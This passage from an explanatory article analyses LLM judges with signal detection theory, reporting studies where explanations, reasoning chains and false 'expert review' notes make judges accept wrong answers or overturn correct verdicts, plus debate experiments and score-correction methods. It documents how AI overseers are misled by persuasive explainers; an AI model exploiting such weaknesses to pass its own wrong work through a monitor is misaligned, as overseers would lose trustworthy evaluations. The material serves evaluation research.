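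Overall accuracy reflects little of this increase in acceptance. With plain explanations, the average judge accepted about 12 more of the 96 wrong answers and about 9 more of the 84 correct ones. These changes nearly cancelled out, so accuracy fell only from 58.3% to just under 57%. At these rejection rates, explanations would have raised accuracy if more than about 54% of the answers had been correct. The share of answers the average judge accepted rose from about 67% to 78%, although only 47% were correct. An evaluator without labels would take that share as the explainer's accuracy, so a model that explains its answers would look better than one that gives the same answers without explanations.

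Judges with similar accuracy can also make very different kinds of errors. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 judge designs whose accuracy ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3%. On one subset of the benchmark, some of these judges erred only by false acceptance and others only by false rejection.

### What the judges were responding to

The controls show that extra text alone does not make these judges lenient. Vacuous explanations moved c slightly towards rejection, and mismatched ones moved it strongly towards rejection for all 14 judges. Padding can still sway judges in other settings. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), where judges compared two responses, the small model Qwen3-1.7B had a verbosity bias of 0.547 under generic padding, against roughly 0.13 for the stronger MiniMax models.

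Acceptance in Cai and colleagues' experiment seems to have depended on whether the explanation supported the answer being judged, not on its rhetoric. Three models rated how rhetorical the persuasive explanations were, and across the 41 techniques these ratings did not correlate with the drop in correct rejections. Plain explanations could also overturn confident verdicts. When a judge had labelled an answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, it accepted the same answer 36% to 39% of the time with a plausible explanation, compared with 10% for a vacuous one.

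The effect does not require the judge to be weaker than the explainer. GPT-5.4 mini answered 52.2% of the questions correctly when it acted as a judge, and five of the other judges did better. Four of those five still rejected fewer wrong answers after reading any of the three plausible kinds of explanation. Knowing the answer did not fully protect judges either. On 70 easy questions, the judges answered 93.2% correctly, yet persuasive explanations cut their rejection of deliberately wrong answers from 84% to 77%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered all 70 correctly and still rejected about 6 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers after reading the persuasive explanations.

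Some judges were far more susceptible than others. The eight open-weight judges lost about 20 points of correct rejections on average, while four of the six proprietary ones lost between 4 and 13. A judge's ability to answer the questions did not reliably predict how much it lost. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 55.6% of them correctly and lost 23 points with plain explanations, while Gemma 3-27B answered 40.6% correctly and lost 10.

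The other two proprietary judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Gemini's criterion rose by 0.11 or 0.12 whether the explanation was plain, step-by-step, persuasive or vacuous, so the content seems to have made little difference. Luna's d′ rose by 0.50 with plain explanations, from a very low value of about 0.17. Vacuous text also raised it by 0.29, so much of the gain may have been unrelated to the reasons given. On a separate set of questions about objects in photographs, explanations made Luna readier to accept as well, while Gemini's rates hardly changed.

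Explanations may raise the ratings of wrong answers more when the judge sees the answer and explanation as a single response, which is how a model's response is usually presented. When Cai and colleagues showed them in separate fields, as they normally did, explanations raised six open-weight judges' ratings of wrong answers by about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Merging the fields into one response increased the effect to between 0.20 and 0.23. When the judges reasoned before their verdict, explanations still raised the ratings by 0.08 to 0.14.

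### Telling the judge to be strict

If explanations mainly move the cut-off, an instruction might move it back. Cai and colleagues added one sentence to the instructions of ten judges reading persuasive explanations. Telling the judges to be conservative in accepting answers raised the average CRR from 24.4% to 30.4% and the average IRR from 11.3% to 14.3%. Their c rose from −0.95 to −0.79, about a third of the way back to the −0.50 they had without explanations, while their d′ stayed close to 0.5. Asking them to work out their own answer first had a smaller effect, and warning them that the explanation might bias them or be persuasive had almost none.

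The instruction affected Gemma 3-12B as the theory predicts, making it much stricter but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its CRR rose from 25.8% to 48.5%, slightly above its level without explanations, and its IRR rose from 9.8% to 24.8%. Its c moved from −0.97 to −0.36, while its d′ stayed at 0.64. The same instruction had almost no effect on InternVL3.5-8B, which rejected 12.5% of wrong answers without it and 11.5% with it. Developers would have to test such an instruction on their own judge, with labelled answers.

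Instructions have a similar effect outside judging. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applied the same formulas to models deciding whether to refuse unsafe requests. System prompts changed how readily the models refused more than how well they told unsafe requests from safe ones. Researchers can shift a person's criterion by changing the rewards for each kind of response, and *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) tested whether sampling temperature, which sets how random a model's output is, would do the same for a model. Temperature was a poor substitute for rewards because it changed discriminability along with the criterion.

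Voting among judges doesn't solve the problem either, because a panel of lenient judges will mostly agree to accept. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) found ordinary voting inadequate for this reason. Letting a minority of judges veto an answer, which in effect makes the panel stricter, worked better, but the judges' low true negative rates limited that rule too.

### Reasoning chains and stronger judges

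Explanations affected weak and strong judges differently in a study of text-only questions. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had judges assess answers with and without the reasoning chain the explainer wrote before answering. Without reasoning first, the judges replied "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. The researchers scored these verdicts against the known answers.

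In one test, the small model Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions collection and got 116 right. After seeing its reasoning, weak judges agreed with the truth less often, while some strong judges agreed with it more often. Agreement fell from 58.2% to 33.2% when Qwen3-8B judged its own answers, and rose from 75.8% to 84.0% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged them. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can sometimes use the reasoning as evidence and find errors in it.

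The separate error rates make that conclusion less certain. Tu and colleagues report each kind of error as a share of all answers. Wrong answers that Qwen3-8B accepted make up 38.2% of the total without reasoning and 65.8% with it. Since 76.8% of the answers were wrong, Qwen3-8B accepted about 50% of the wrong answers without reasoning and 86% with it. The table converts the other figures in the same way.

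| Judge | Reasoning shown | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | c | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | no | 50% | 16% | −0.50 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 86% | 4% | −1.39 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | no | 29% | 9% | −0.37 | 1.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | yes | 8% | 44% | 0.64 | 1.59 |

Claude became much stricter. It caught most of the wrong answers it had previously accepted, but it also rejected 51 of the 116 correct answers, up from 11. Its agreement rose because most answers were wrong; a judge that rejected everything would have scored 76.8%. If half the answers had been correct and the error rates had stayed the same, Claude's accuracy would have fallen from about 81% without the reasoning to 74% with it, and Qwen3-8B's from 67% to 55%. With only 116 correct answers, the falls in d′ could partly be chance, but these figures give no evidence that either judge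 discriminated better with the reasoning.

Some of Claude's extra rejections may have been reasonable, though. Tu and colleagues note that flawed reasoning can lead to a correct answer. Rejecting such a response is an error if the judge is scoring the answer, but may be right if it is scoring the explanation.

On the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K, where 94% of the answers were correct, the same leniency made the weak judge look better. Showing Qwen3-8B the reasoning raised its agreement from 75.2% to 94.6%, even though it also raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 40% to 87%. Tu and colleagues also built a set of harder mathematics problems with 70 correct and 70 wrong answers, where neither leniency nor strictness raises agreement by itself. On that set, reasoning lowered the agreement of five of the six judges, including all three strong ones, but not that of Llama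 3.1 8B, a weak judge.

A better explainer misled the strong judges as well. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 46.4% of the factual questions correctly, twice Qwen3-8B's share. Claude accepted 12% of DeepSeek's wrong answers without the reasoning and 63% with it. GPT-4o's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 17% to 87%. With the reasoning, Claude also rejected more of the correct answers, so its d′ fell from about 2.6 to 0.4. A stricter cut-off cannot repair this loss of discrimination. The result fits the earlier finding that judges reject a smaller share of wrong solutions as explainers improve. Here the answers were the same in both conditions, so the reasoning must have caused the change. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's chains looked plausible and well structured even when they were wrong, but they did not test this directly.

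They did test two features of Qwen3-8B's chains by editing them. First they inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, to break up the flow. At the start of the chain, these statements cut the share of answers accepted by Qwen3-8B from 91.0% to 61.0% and by GPT-4o from 48.6% to 18.4%. At the end of the chain, the shares fell only to 86.0% and 39.2%. They then made the inserted statements false, for example by giving the Earth a 100-day orbit. This usually lowered acceptance further, but making more of the statements false did not reliably have a larger effect. With all four false, GPT-4o accepted 23.4% of answers, more than the 18.4% it accepted when all four were true.

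None of these insertions were relevant to whether the answer was right. Tu and colleagues report only how many answers the judges accepted, so d′ can't be calculated from their figures. But DeepSeek-V3.1 clearly rejected too many answers in one case. After the true statements were added at the start, it accepted 1.0% of the answers, although 44.8% were correct. Judges therefore seem to treat a smooth chain as a sign that its answer is right, which favours any explainer that writes smoothly when it is wrong.

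### Cases that one cut-off cannot fix

A judge can be lenient and also poor at telling faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, as judges were when they rated the correctness of explanations in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*. Their ratings had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.56 for fidelity, which corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.14 to 0.21 if ratings follow the bell curves of equal width assumed in signal detection theory. Accepting only explanations rated 5 would make such a judge stricter, but the judge would reject faithful explanations almost as often as unfaithful ones.

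A single d′ can also hide a kind of error that the judge misses, because the theory places all wrong answers on one curve. If the earlier judge, which caught all 60 division errors and accepted all 40 checks that stopped too early, also rejects 10% of correct answers, its d′ over all the wrong answers is about 1.5, which looks respectable. But its d′ for the checks that stopped too early is zero or lower, because it accepts them at least as readily as correct answers.

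*OSReward* (2026) found a similar concentration of errors among judges that scored whether AI agents operating computers had completed their tasks, rather than scoring explanations. Two-thirds of all the judges' errors were cases of accepting an incomplete task as a success, and this was the most common error for every judge. *OSReward* suggests telling judges to verify completion explicitly, but leaves testing this to future work. For the explanation of 221, the equivalent would be an instruction to check that the divisions include every prime up to the square root, but someone would have to know about that gap before writing the instruction.

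## What the judge believed before reading

A judge's criterion applies to every answer, while a prior belief favours one answer to a particular question. A judge with a low criterion will readily accept an explanation of why 221 is prime or one of why it is not. A judge that already believes 221 is prime will accept the first explanation but need more persuading by the second. An evaluator can tell these judges apart by giving each of them both explanations in separate sessions. The lenient judge will tend to accept both, and the judge with a strong prior will accept the one it already agreed with.

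The values of c and d′ alone do not show whether the explanations affected a judge's verdicts. Suppose a judge ignores every explanation, accepts the answers it already believed and rejects the rest. If its beliefs are right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, it accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. It then looks unbiased and fairly discerning, with a c of 0 and a d′ of 1.68.

### Two judges, one explanation

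Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an explanation should change a judge's mind. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this explanation if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose two judges read the same explanation and both put the ratio at 3.

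| | Prior probability | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Judge B | 0.8 | 4 | 12 | 0.92 |

If both accept any claim they think is more likely true than false, A rejects this one and B accepts it. Neither has made a mistake, because they gave the explanation the same weight and may have had good but different reasons for their priors. A would need a likelihood ratio above 4 to accept. B would accept even at a ratio of 0.3, which would mean the explanation counts against the claim.

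A score of 0.92 therefore depends on both the explanation's strength and the judge's prior. Dividing the odds after reading by the odds before separates the two and recovers the 3 in both cases, but the evaluator has to ask for the judge's probability before showing it the explanation. Subtracting the prior doesn't separate them, since A's probability rose by 23 points and B's by 12.

The likelihood ratio also depends on who wrote the explanation. If an explainer can argue equally well for either answer, its explanation is equally probable whether the claim is true or false, so the ratio is 1. A judge that knows this should keep its prior, and its verdict will contain no information about the explanation. A judge much weaker than the explainer may often be in this position.

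### People with views of their own

An experiment on claims about COVID-19 shows how much human judges' prior beliefs affect their verdicts. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics. Before and after three rounds with GPT-4o, each participant judged whether a claim was true. GPT-4o acted either as two opposing debaters or as one consultant arguing for a randomly assigned position. The researchers scored the verdicts on the claims, not the arguments. The table, calculated from their accuracy figures, shows how often participants finally accepted the consultant's position.

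| Consultant's position | Judge agreed beforehand | Judge disagreed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 89.6% of 135 sessions | 74.7% of 83 sessions |
| Wrong | 81.1% of 90 sessions | 50.7% of 140 sessions |

The judge accepted correct positions 15 percentage points more often when it already agreed with them, and wrong positions 30 points more often. The signal-detection criterion c, which is lower when a judge accepts more readily, was −1.07 when the judge already agreed and −0.34 when it did not, so a prior belief acts like an acceptance threshold that changes from question to question. People chose their own first verdicts, and some claims may have been easier to argue for than others, so prior agreement may not explain the whole difference.

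A person's general outlook poorly predicted these first verdicts. Before the debates, the mainstream group was right 64.2% of the time and the sceptics 62.0%. Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. Consultancy lowered the mainstream group's accuracy from 63.4% to about 56% and raised the sceptics' from 59.3% to 64.3%.

In the mainstream group, debate and consultancy corrected almost the same share of wrong first verdicts, 43% and 42%. Debate did better because people abandoned only 13% of their correct first verdicts after a debate, compared with 36% after a consultancy. Some of the harm from consultancy arose because consultants were assigned their positions at random, so they were wrong about half the time.

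Judges can also have a prior about the explainer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that an AI system was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The system answered 75% of the questions correctly, and each question had two options. A judge who learns which option such a system favours therefore has evidence for that option, with a likelihood ratio of 0.75/0.25, or 3, before reading any explanation.

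In their first study, 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, talked to GPT-3.5 about each, and answered again. Half went straight to the conversation, and their odds on the model's answer rose about fivefold on average, more than the model's accuracy alone would justify. The other half first read arguments for both options, and their odds rose about threefold. This second group was more accurate than the first when the model was wrong, but that comparison was exploratory, and reading the arguments had no significant benefit overall. Both groups scored below the 75% they would have got by always agreeing with the model.

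In the second study, 106 freelancers had much more time. They read a long answer by GPT-4 to each of 48 questions and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Their confidence in the answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong, and a bonus of $15 per correct answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's statements, but the study cannot show whether they searched selectively or misread what they found. Ten other people who did the research without seeing an AI answer were right 73% of the time, about the same as those who saw one (73% to 74%).

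Recchia and colleagues also warn of an "implicit consultancy" effect. If evaluators know or can guess what a capable model would say, that belief may influence their verdicts before any debate or other safeguard begins.

### The same debates before people and models

Carro and colleagues compared human and model judges on the same questions. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, on 100 subtopics in science and technology. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it funded research into such flights and gave up. The judge chose a statement and gave a confidence from 0 to 100, then read three rounds of argument by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The researchers analysed 507 human judgments and more than 75,000 model judgments, scoring the chosen statements rather than the arguments.

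The human judges first said what they believed about the general topic, such as whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. About half held the false belief. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Judges who began with the false belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, and the others from 61.7% to 70.2%. In consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although confidence rose from 57 to 73.

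Confidence was more informative after debate. In a pool that included people who would later discuss the debate in groups, 61.3% of the verdicts were correct. Among verdicts with a confidence of at least 75, 74.0% were correct. At a threshold of 85, 75.0% were correct, but only 27.6% of all the verdicts met it.

The model judges in the next table received no suggested belief. The last two columns, worked out from the published percentages, show how often judges changed their first answers.

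| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
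| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |

Only the changes for people and GPT-5.2 were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues conclude that people correct their judgments through debate and weaker models mostly do not. But people had far more mistakes to correct, and GPT-5.2 and the two Gemini models corrected a larger share of their mistakes than people did, though the counts are small. The conclusion is a much better fit for Claude Sonnet 4, which abandoned more than three correct answers for every mistake it corrected.

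The human result has a similar weakness. The debate group started 10 points below the consultancy group, and below the 50% expected from guessing. After reading, the two groups were 9 points apart, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −6 to +24, so their final accuracies do not show that debate was better.

The changes of mind are stronger evidence. People who simply guessed again would change right and wrong answers at the same rate. After consultancy, people came close to this, correcting 41% of their mistakes and abandoning 44% of their right answers. After debate, they corrected 35% of their mistakes and abandoned 11% of their right answers. So debate did help people, mainly by keeping them from abandoning correct answers, as in the COVID-19 experiment.

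The small open-weight models did worse. Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B fell by about 10 points each, but neither of those two drops was significant. Much of the decline came from the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Preferring the first argument is different from holding a prior belief about the question or failing to revise one.

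### Beliefs supplied by a prompt

Because the models knew most of the answers, Carro and colleagues also tried to give them false beliefs. A system prompt stated a general belief and told the judge to respond "authentically from this perspective". The instructions for the final verdict told it to use only this belief and the arguments, not its general knowledge, and to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

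Judges with a false belief mostly kept it:

| Judge with a false belief | True statement chosen before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 26.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected itself most often, but it still chose the false statement four times out of five. In the experiments with several judges, those with a false belief were less confident when they chose the true statement than when they chose the false one. Keeping only confident verdicts would therefore have discarded many correct ones.

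These results may measure obedience more than belief. GPT-5.2 chose the true statement 90.4% of the time after debates without the prompt and 5.6% of the time with it. A short prompt seems unlikely to have erased what the model knew. More likely, the model took it as an instruction about which answer to give. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have seen a conflict in their instructions, and that this may explain part of the results.

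Consultancy did weaken the assigned beliefs somewhat. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy with a false belief rose from 11% to 21% after consultancy, and its accuracy with a true belief fell from 92% to 75%. In a debate, both sides have an advocate. If their arguments seem equally strong, a judge that has to ignore its own knowledge can only rely on the assigned belief, which is what Bayes' rule recommends when the likelihood ratio is near 1.

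Research on implanting beliefs also suggests that prompts change a model's beliefs only superficially. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used system prompts to convince Llama 3.3 70B of false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. The model applied the facts in tasks such as writing code for an oven. But it often abandoned them when a second model argued against them for four turns, and its internal representations of them differed from those of facts it had learned in training. False facts held up much better when the researchers fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents that supported them, unless the facts contradicted basic knowledge.

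If prompted beliefs are this shallow, the judges in the debate experiment probably kept theirs because of the instructions and because one debater defended the false statement. Using judges fine-tuned to hold false beliefs would better test whether debate can correct a model.

A prompt can also change a verdict after the judge has found the right answer. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that had tools to check whether an AI agent had completed a task, rather than judges of explanations. Adding a false note that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. One judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been copied and then failed the agent anyway.

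Another model compared the judges' work with and without the note. It found that in 67% to 75% of the harmful changes by the two Claude judges, the judge had investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the expert. An expert's opinion is evidence, but it should count for little against a direct check. "Obedience" may be too narrow a word for this behaviour. Brown and colleagues found that telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 that an error was present swayed it far more than asking it to check for the error.

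A judge can become more accurate when its prompt describes a person without telling it which answer to give. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o judges the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. These judges reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona and 70.1% for people. The debaters were also GPT-4o, so this experiment had no capability gap between models.

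### Panels of judges

Adding judges helps little if they all start from the same belief, because priors can cancel out only if the members of a panel hold different ones. Seven copies of Judge A, for example, would all put the claim at 0.43 and reject it.

Majority voting added to the benefit of debate for people. Carro and colleagues formed groups of three who had read the same debate and counted their votes before and after it. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, while individual members gained only about 13 points. Weighting the votes by confidence gave 45.8% and 65.3%. Discussion didn't add to the benefit. When people talked in groups after reading a debate, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

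The researchers assigned beliefs to the judges in the model panels. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the majority vote after debate was right 95.5% of the time when two copies had the true belief and 12.1% when two had the false one, so the vote mostly reflected which belief the researchers had given the majority. Accuracy averaged 53.8% over both kinds of panel. With seven judges it was 56.3%, not a significant improvement.

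Making three copies of the judge agree on a verdict lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Copies in the minority changed their answers 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for those in the majority.

Discussion helped panels that mixed five different models. With seven judges, it raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels of seven Claude copies fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the mixed panels, outnumbered judges with the false belief switched to the correct answer 27.8% of the time, and outnumbered judges with the true belief abandoned it 11.1% of the time. Among the Claude copies, these rates were 8.6% and 16.5%.

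The mixed panels also differed in their judges' demographic personas, so the experiment can't show whether varying the models or varying the personas helped. These panels were also more accurate before the debate (61.3% compared with 50.5%) because their judges followed the false beliefs less closely. Some of the apparent benefit of diversity may therefore have come from judges that still used their own knowledge.

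## Calibration and the correction of judges' scores

Human judges of debates were right more often when they were more confident. If the same were true of a weak model judge, an evaluator could keep its confident verdicts and send the rest to a person. This depends on the judge's *calibration*, a term with two meanings when applied to judges.

A judge's confidence is calibrated if 80% of the answers it rates 80% likely to be correct are correct, and the same holds for every other percentage. Its pass rate is calibrated if the share of answers it accepts equals the share that are correct. This can happen by luck, when wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out. For example, if a judge wrongly accepts 20 answers out of 100 and wrongly rejects 20 others, its pass rate is calibrated even though 40 of its verdicts are wrong.

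A judge can be calibrated in both senses even if it cannot distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are correct. A judge that gives every answer a 90% chance of being correct and accepts 90 at random meets both conditions, but its d′ is 0.

### Stated confidence in weak and strong judges

Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 14 judges to choose the better of two responses and state their confidence. The 350 pairs came from JudgeBench, where one response is correct and the other is subtly wrong. The study therefore scored choices between responses, not ratings of explanations. The researchers grouped the verdicts by stated confidence and measured the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. The weighted average of these gaps is the expected calibration error.

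The last column of the table adds accuracy and calibration error, which gives the highest average confidence that the judge can have stated.

| Judge | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average confidence, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 12 points | 89% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 26 points | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 56% | 33 points | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 27% | 57 points | 84% |
| Mistral Nemo | 20% | 74 points | 95% |

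Most of the error was overconfidence, so the true averages are probably close to these limits. The weak judges were therefore about as confident as the strong ones but were right far less often. The weakest judges' exact figures are uncertain, because even guessing between two responses should give 50% accuracy. Those judges may have preferred the subtly wrong responses, or the scoring may have counted unusable replies as errors.

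Asking a judge the same question several times did not reliably improve its calibration. When Tian and colleagues asked GPT-4o ten times and took the share of identical verdicts as its confidence, its calibration error rose from 39 to 47 points. If a judge makes the same mistake every time, this method assigns high confidence to the wrong verdict.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, had judges give the probability that an answer was correct and graded them by Brier score, the average squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). Lower is better. Eight judges with 1 to 7 billion parameters averaged 0.414, four newer ones with 7 to 9 billion averaged 0.299, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.232. Both groups of small judges did worse on average than a judge that always gives 0.5, which would score 0.25. The Brier score also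 depends on how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones, so these differences do not reflect calibration alone. The answers came from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a weak judge may do even worse with a strong explainer.

The probabilities that a model assigns to the words of its verdict are another possible measure of confidence. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that, for three small open models, Qwen3.5 4B, 9B and 27B, these probabilities were worse than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.32 to 0.49, so keeping only the most confident verdicts would have tended to keep more of the mistakes than choosing at random.

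Results for newer and larger judges are better. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, told judges that they had been overconfident in the past and asked them to argue both sides before deciding whether a source supported a text. These instructions cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error from 8.9% to 3.8%, but older models, such as GPT-4o, lost accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested models on answering questions rather than judging, found that larger models and more reasoning generally improved calibration, but newer models were not always better.

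An evaluator with labels can also recalibrate a judge by fitting a curve that maps its stated confidence to the true frequency of correct answers. Such curves often fail on a new task. Afrin and Shihab fitted a standard two-parameter curve on one task and used it on another, which made the judge's probabilities worse in 34% of 448 cases. A one-parameter curve fitted to just 16 labelled answers from the new task made them worse in 9%. Neither curve makes a judge better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, because a rising curve doesn't change the order in which the judge ranks them.

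### From the pass rate to the true rate

An evaluator who only wants to know how often an explainer is right can work with the pass rate instead of the judge's confidence. Let p be the true share of correct answers and s the share that the judge accepts. Correct answers that the judge accepts make up p·TPR of the total, where TPR is the true positive rate. Wrong answers that it accepts make up (1 − p)(1 − TNR), where TNR is the true negative rate. The expected score is therefore

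s = p·TPR + (1 − p)(1 − TNR).

Collecting the terms in p gives

s = (1 − TNR) + p(TPR + TNR − 1),

and solving for p gives

p = (s + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

The middle line shows how the judge affects the score. The judge would pass a fraction 1 − TNR of the answers even if all of them were wrong, and each extra point of true accuracy adds only TPR + TNR − 1 points to the pass rate. This factor, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. When it is 0, the score contains no information about p and the formula fails.

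*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. The paper also shows that an imperfect judge's pass rate equals the true accuracy p only when p is (1 − TNR)/(2 − TPR − TNR). For a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.70, that is 0.75. This judge overstates an explainer's accuracy when it is below 75% and understates it when it is above. So a judge whose pass rate is right for one explainer will understate the accuracy of a better one, even if the judge's error rates stay the same.

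### Correcting one explainer with another's error rates

The judge's error rates often change from one explainer to another, because stronger explainers make errors that are harder to detect. For example, two explainers could both be right 60% of the time, but the second could make subtler errors.

| | First explainer | Second explainer |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Judge's TPR | 0.90 | 0.92 |
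| Judge's TNR | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Raw score | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Corrected with the first explainer's rates | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Corrected with its own rates | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The second explainer's raw score is 0.6 × 0.92 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.792. Correcting it with the rates measured on the first explainer gives (0.792 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.82, which is further from the true accuracy of 0.6 than the raw score is. The correction fails because the judge passes 60% of the second explainer's wrong answers, compared with 30% of the first's. Dividing by 0.6 then increases the second explainer's false lead from 13 points to 22.

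The judge's confidence becomes inaccurate in the same way. Of the answers it accepts, 82% are correct for the first explainer (0.54 out of 0.66) and 70% for the second (0.552 out of 0.792). A judge that reported 82% confidence in every answer it accepted would be well calibrated on the first explainer and overconfident on the second.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a similar failure with real models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. The judge saw each model's reasoning without the final answer and said whether the reasoning was accurate and led to the correct answer. The judge was therefore scoring the explanation, but Fiedler checked its verdicts against the correctness of the final answer. The table shows the biology results with Mistral Large as the judge. The estimates are medians over resampled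 data, so the differences do not match exactly.

| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Raw score | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 |
| Corrected with rates measured on Qwen | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 |
| Corrected with each model's own rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction more than doubled its false lead. The 95% interval for that lead, 19 to 49 points, was far from the true difference. The cause differs from the one in the invented example. Mistral Large rejected only 35% of Gemma's wrong solutions and 40% of Qwen's, but it accepted 99% of Qwen's correct solutions and only 75% of Gemma's. Some of the correct solutions it rejected may have deserved rejection because they reached the right answer through poor reasoning.

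Using each model's own rates removed the false lead but gave no useful estimate. For Gemma, J was only 0.09, and dividing by such a small number magnifies sampling error, so the interval for its accuracy ran from 0% to 100%. The shared correction had produced the false lead even though both of Fiedler's judges were larger than the models they graded, so an evaluator can't assume that a stronger judge makes a shared correction safe.

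### Whether to use the judge at all

An evaluator who has labels for an explainer's answers could ignore the judge and report the share labeled correct. Suppose people label 200 randomly chosen answers from each explainer in the invented example, and the judge grades so many more that its pass rate is known almost exactly. The table gives approximate 95% margins around the true 60%, calculated from standard formulas.

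| Method | First explainer | Second explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate corrected with the explainer's own rates | ± 8.6 points | ± 16.2 points |
| 200 labels without the judge | ± 6.8 points | ± 6.8 points |
| Labels and judge in the best combination | ± 5.3 points | ± 6.3 points |

Correcting the pass rate is worse than ignoring the judge in both cases, because errors in the estimated TPR and TNR carry over into the result. Lee and colleagues work out that, when TPR and TNR are equal, the correction does better only if both are above about 0.85 and the explainer's accuracy is not too close to 0 or 1. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot responses, met this condition, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1 mini met it on the benchmark AlpacaEval.

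Even so, the correction has an advantage when the labels are old, because it remains valid if the share of correct answers has changed but the judge's TPR and TNR have not. Lee and colleagues consider constant TPR and TNR realistic because the judge and its instructions stay the same. This assumption is reasonable for new answers from the same explainer, but much less so for a new explainer, as Fiedler's results show.

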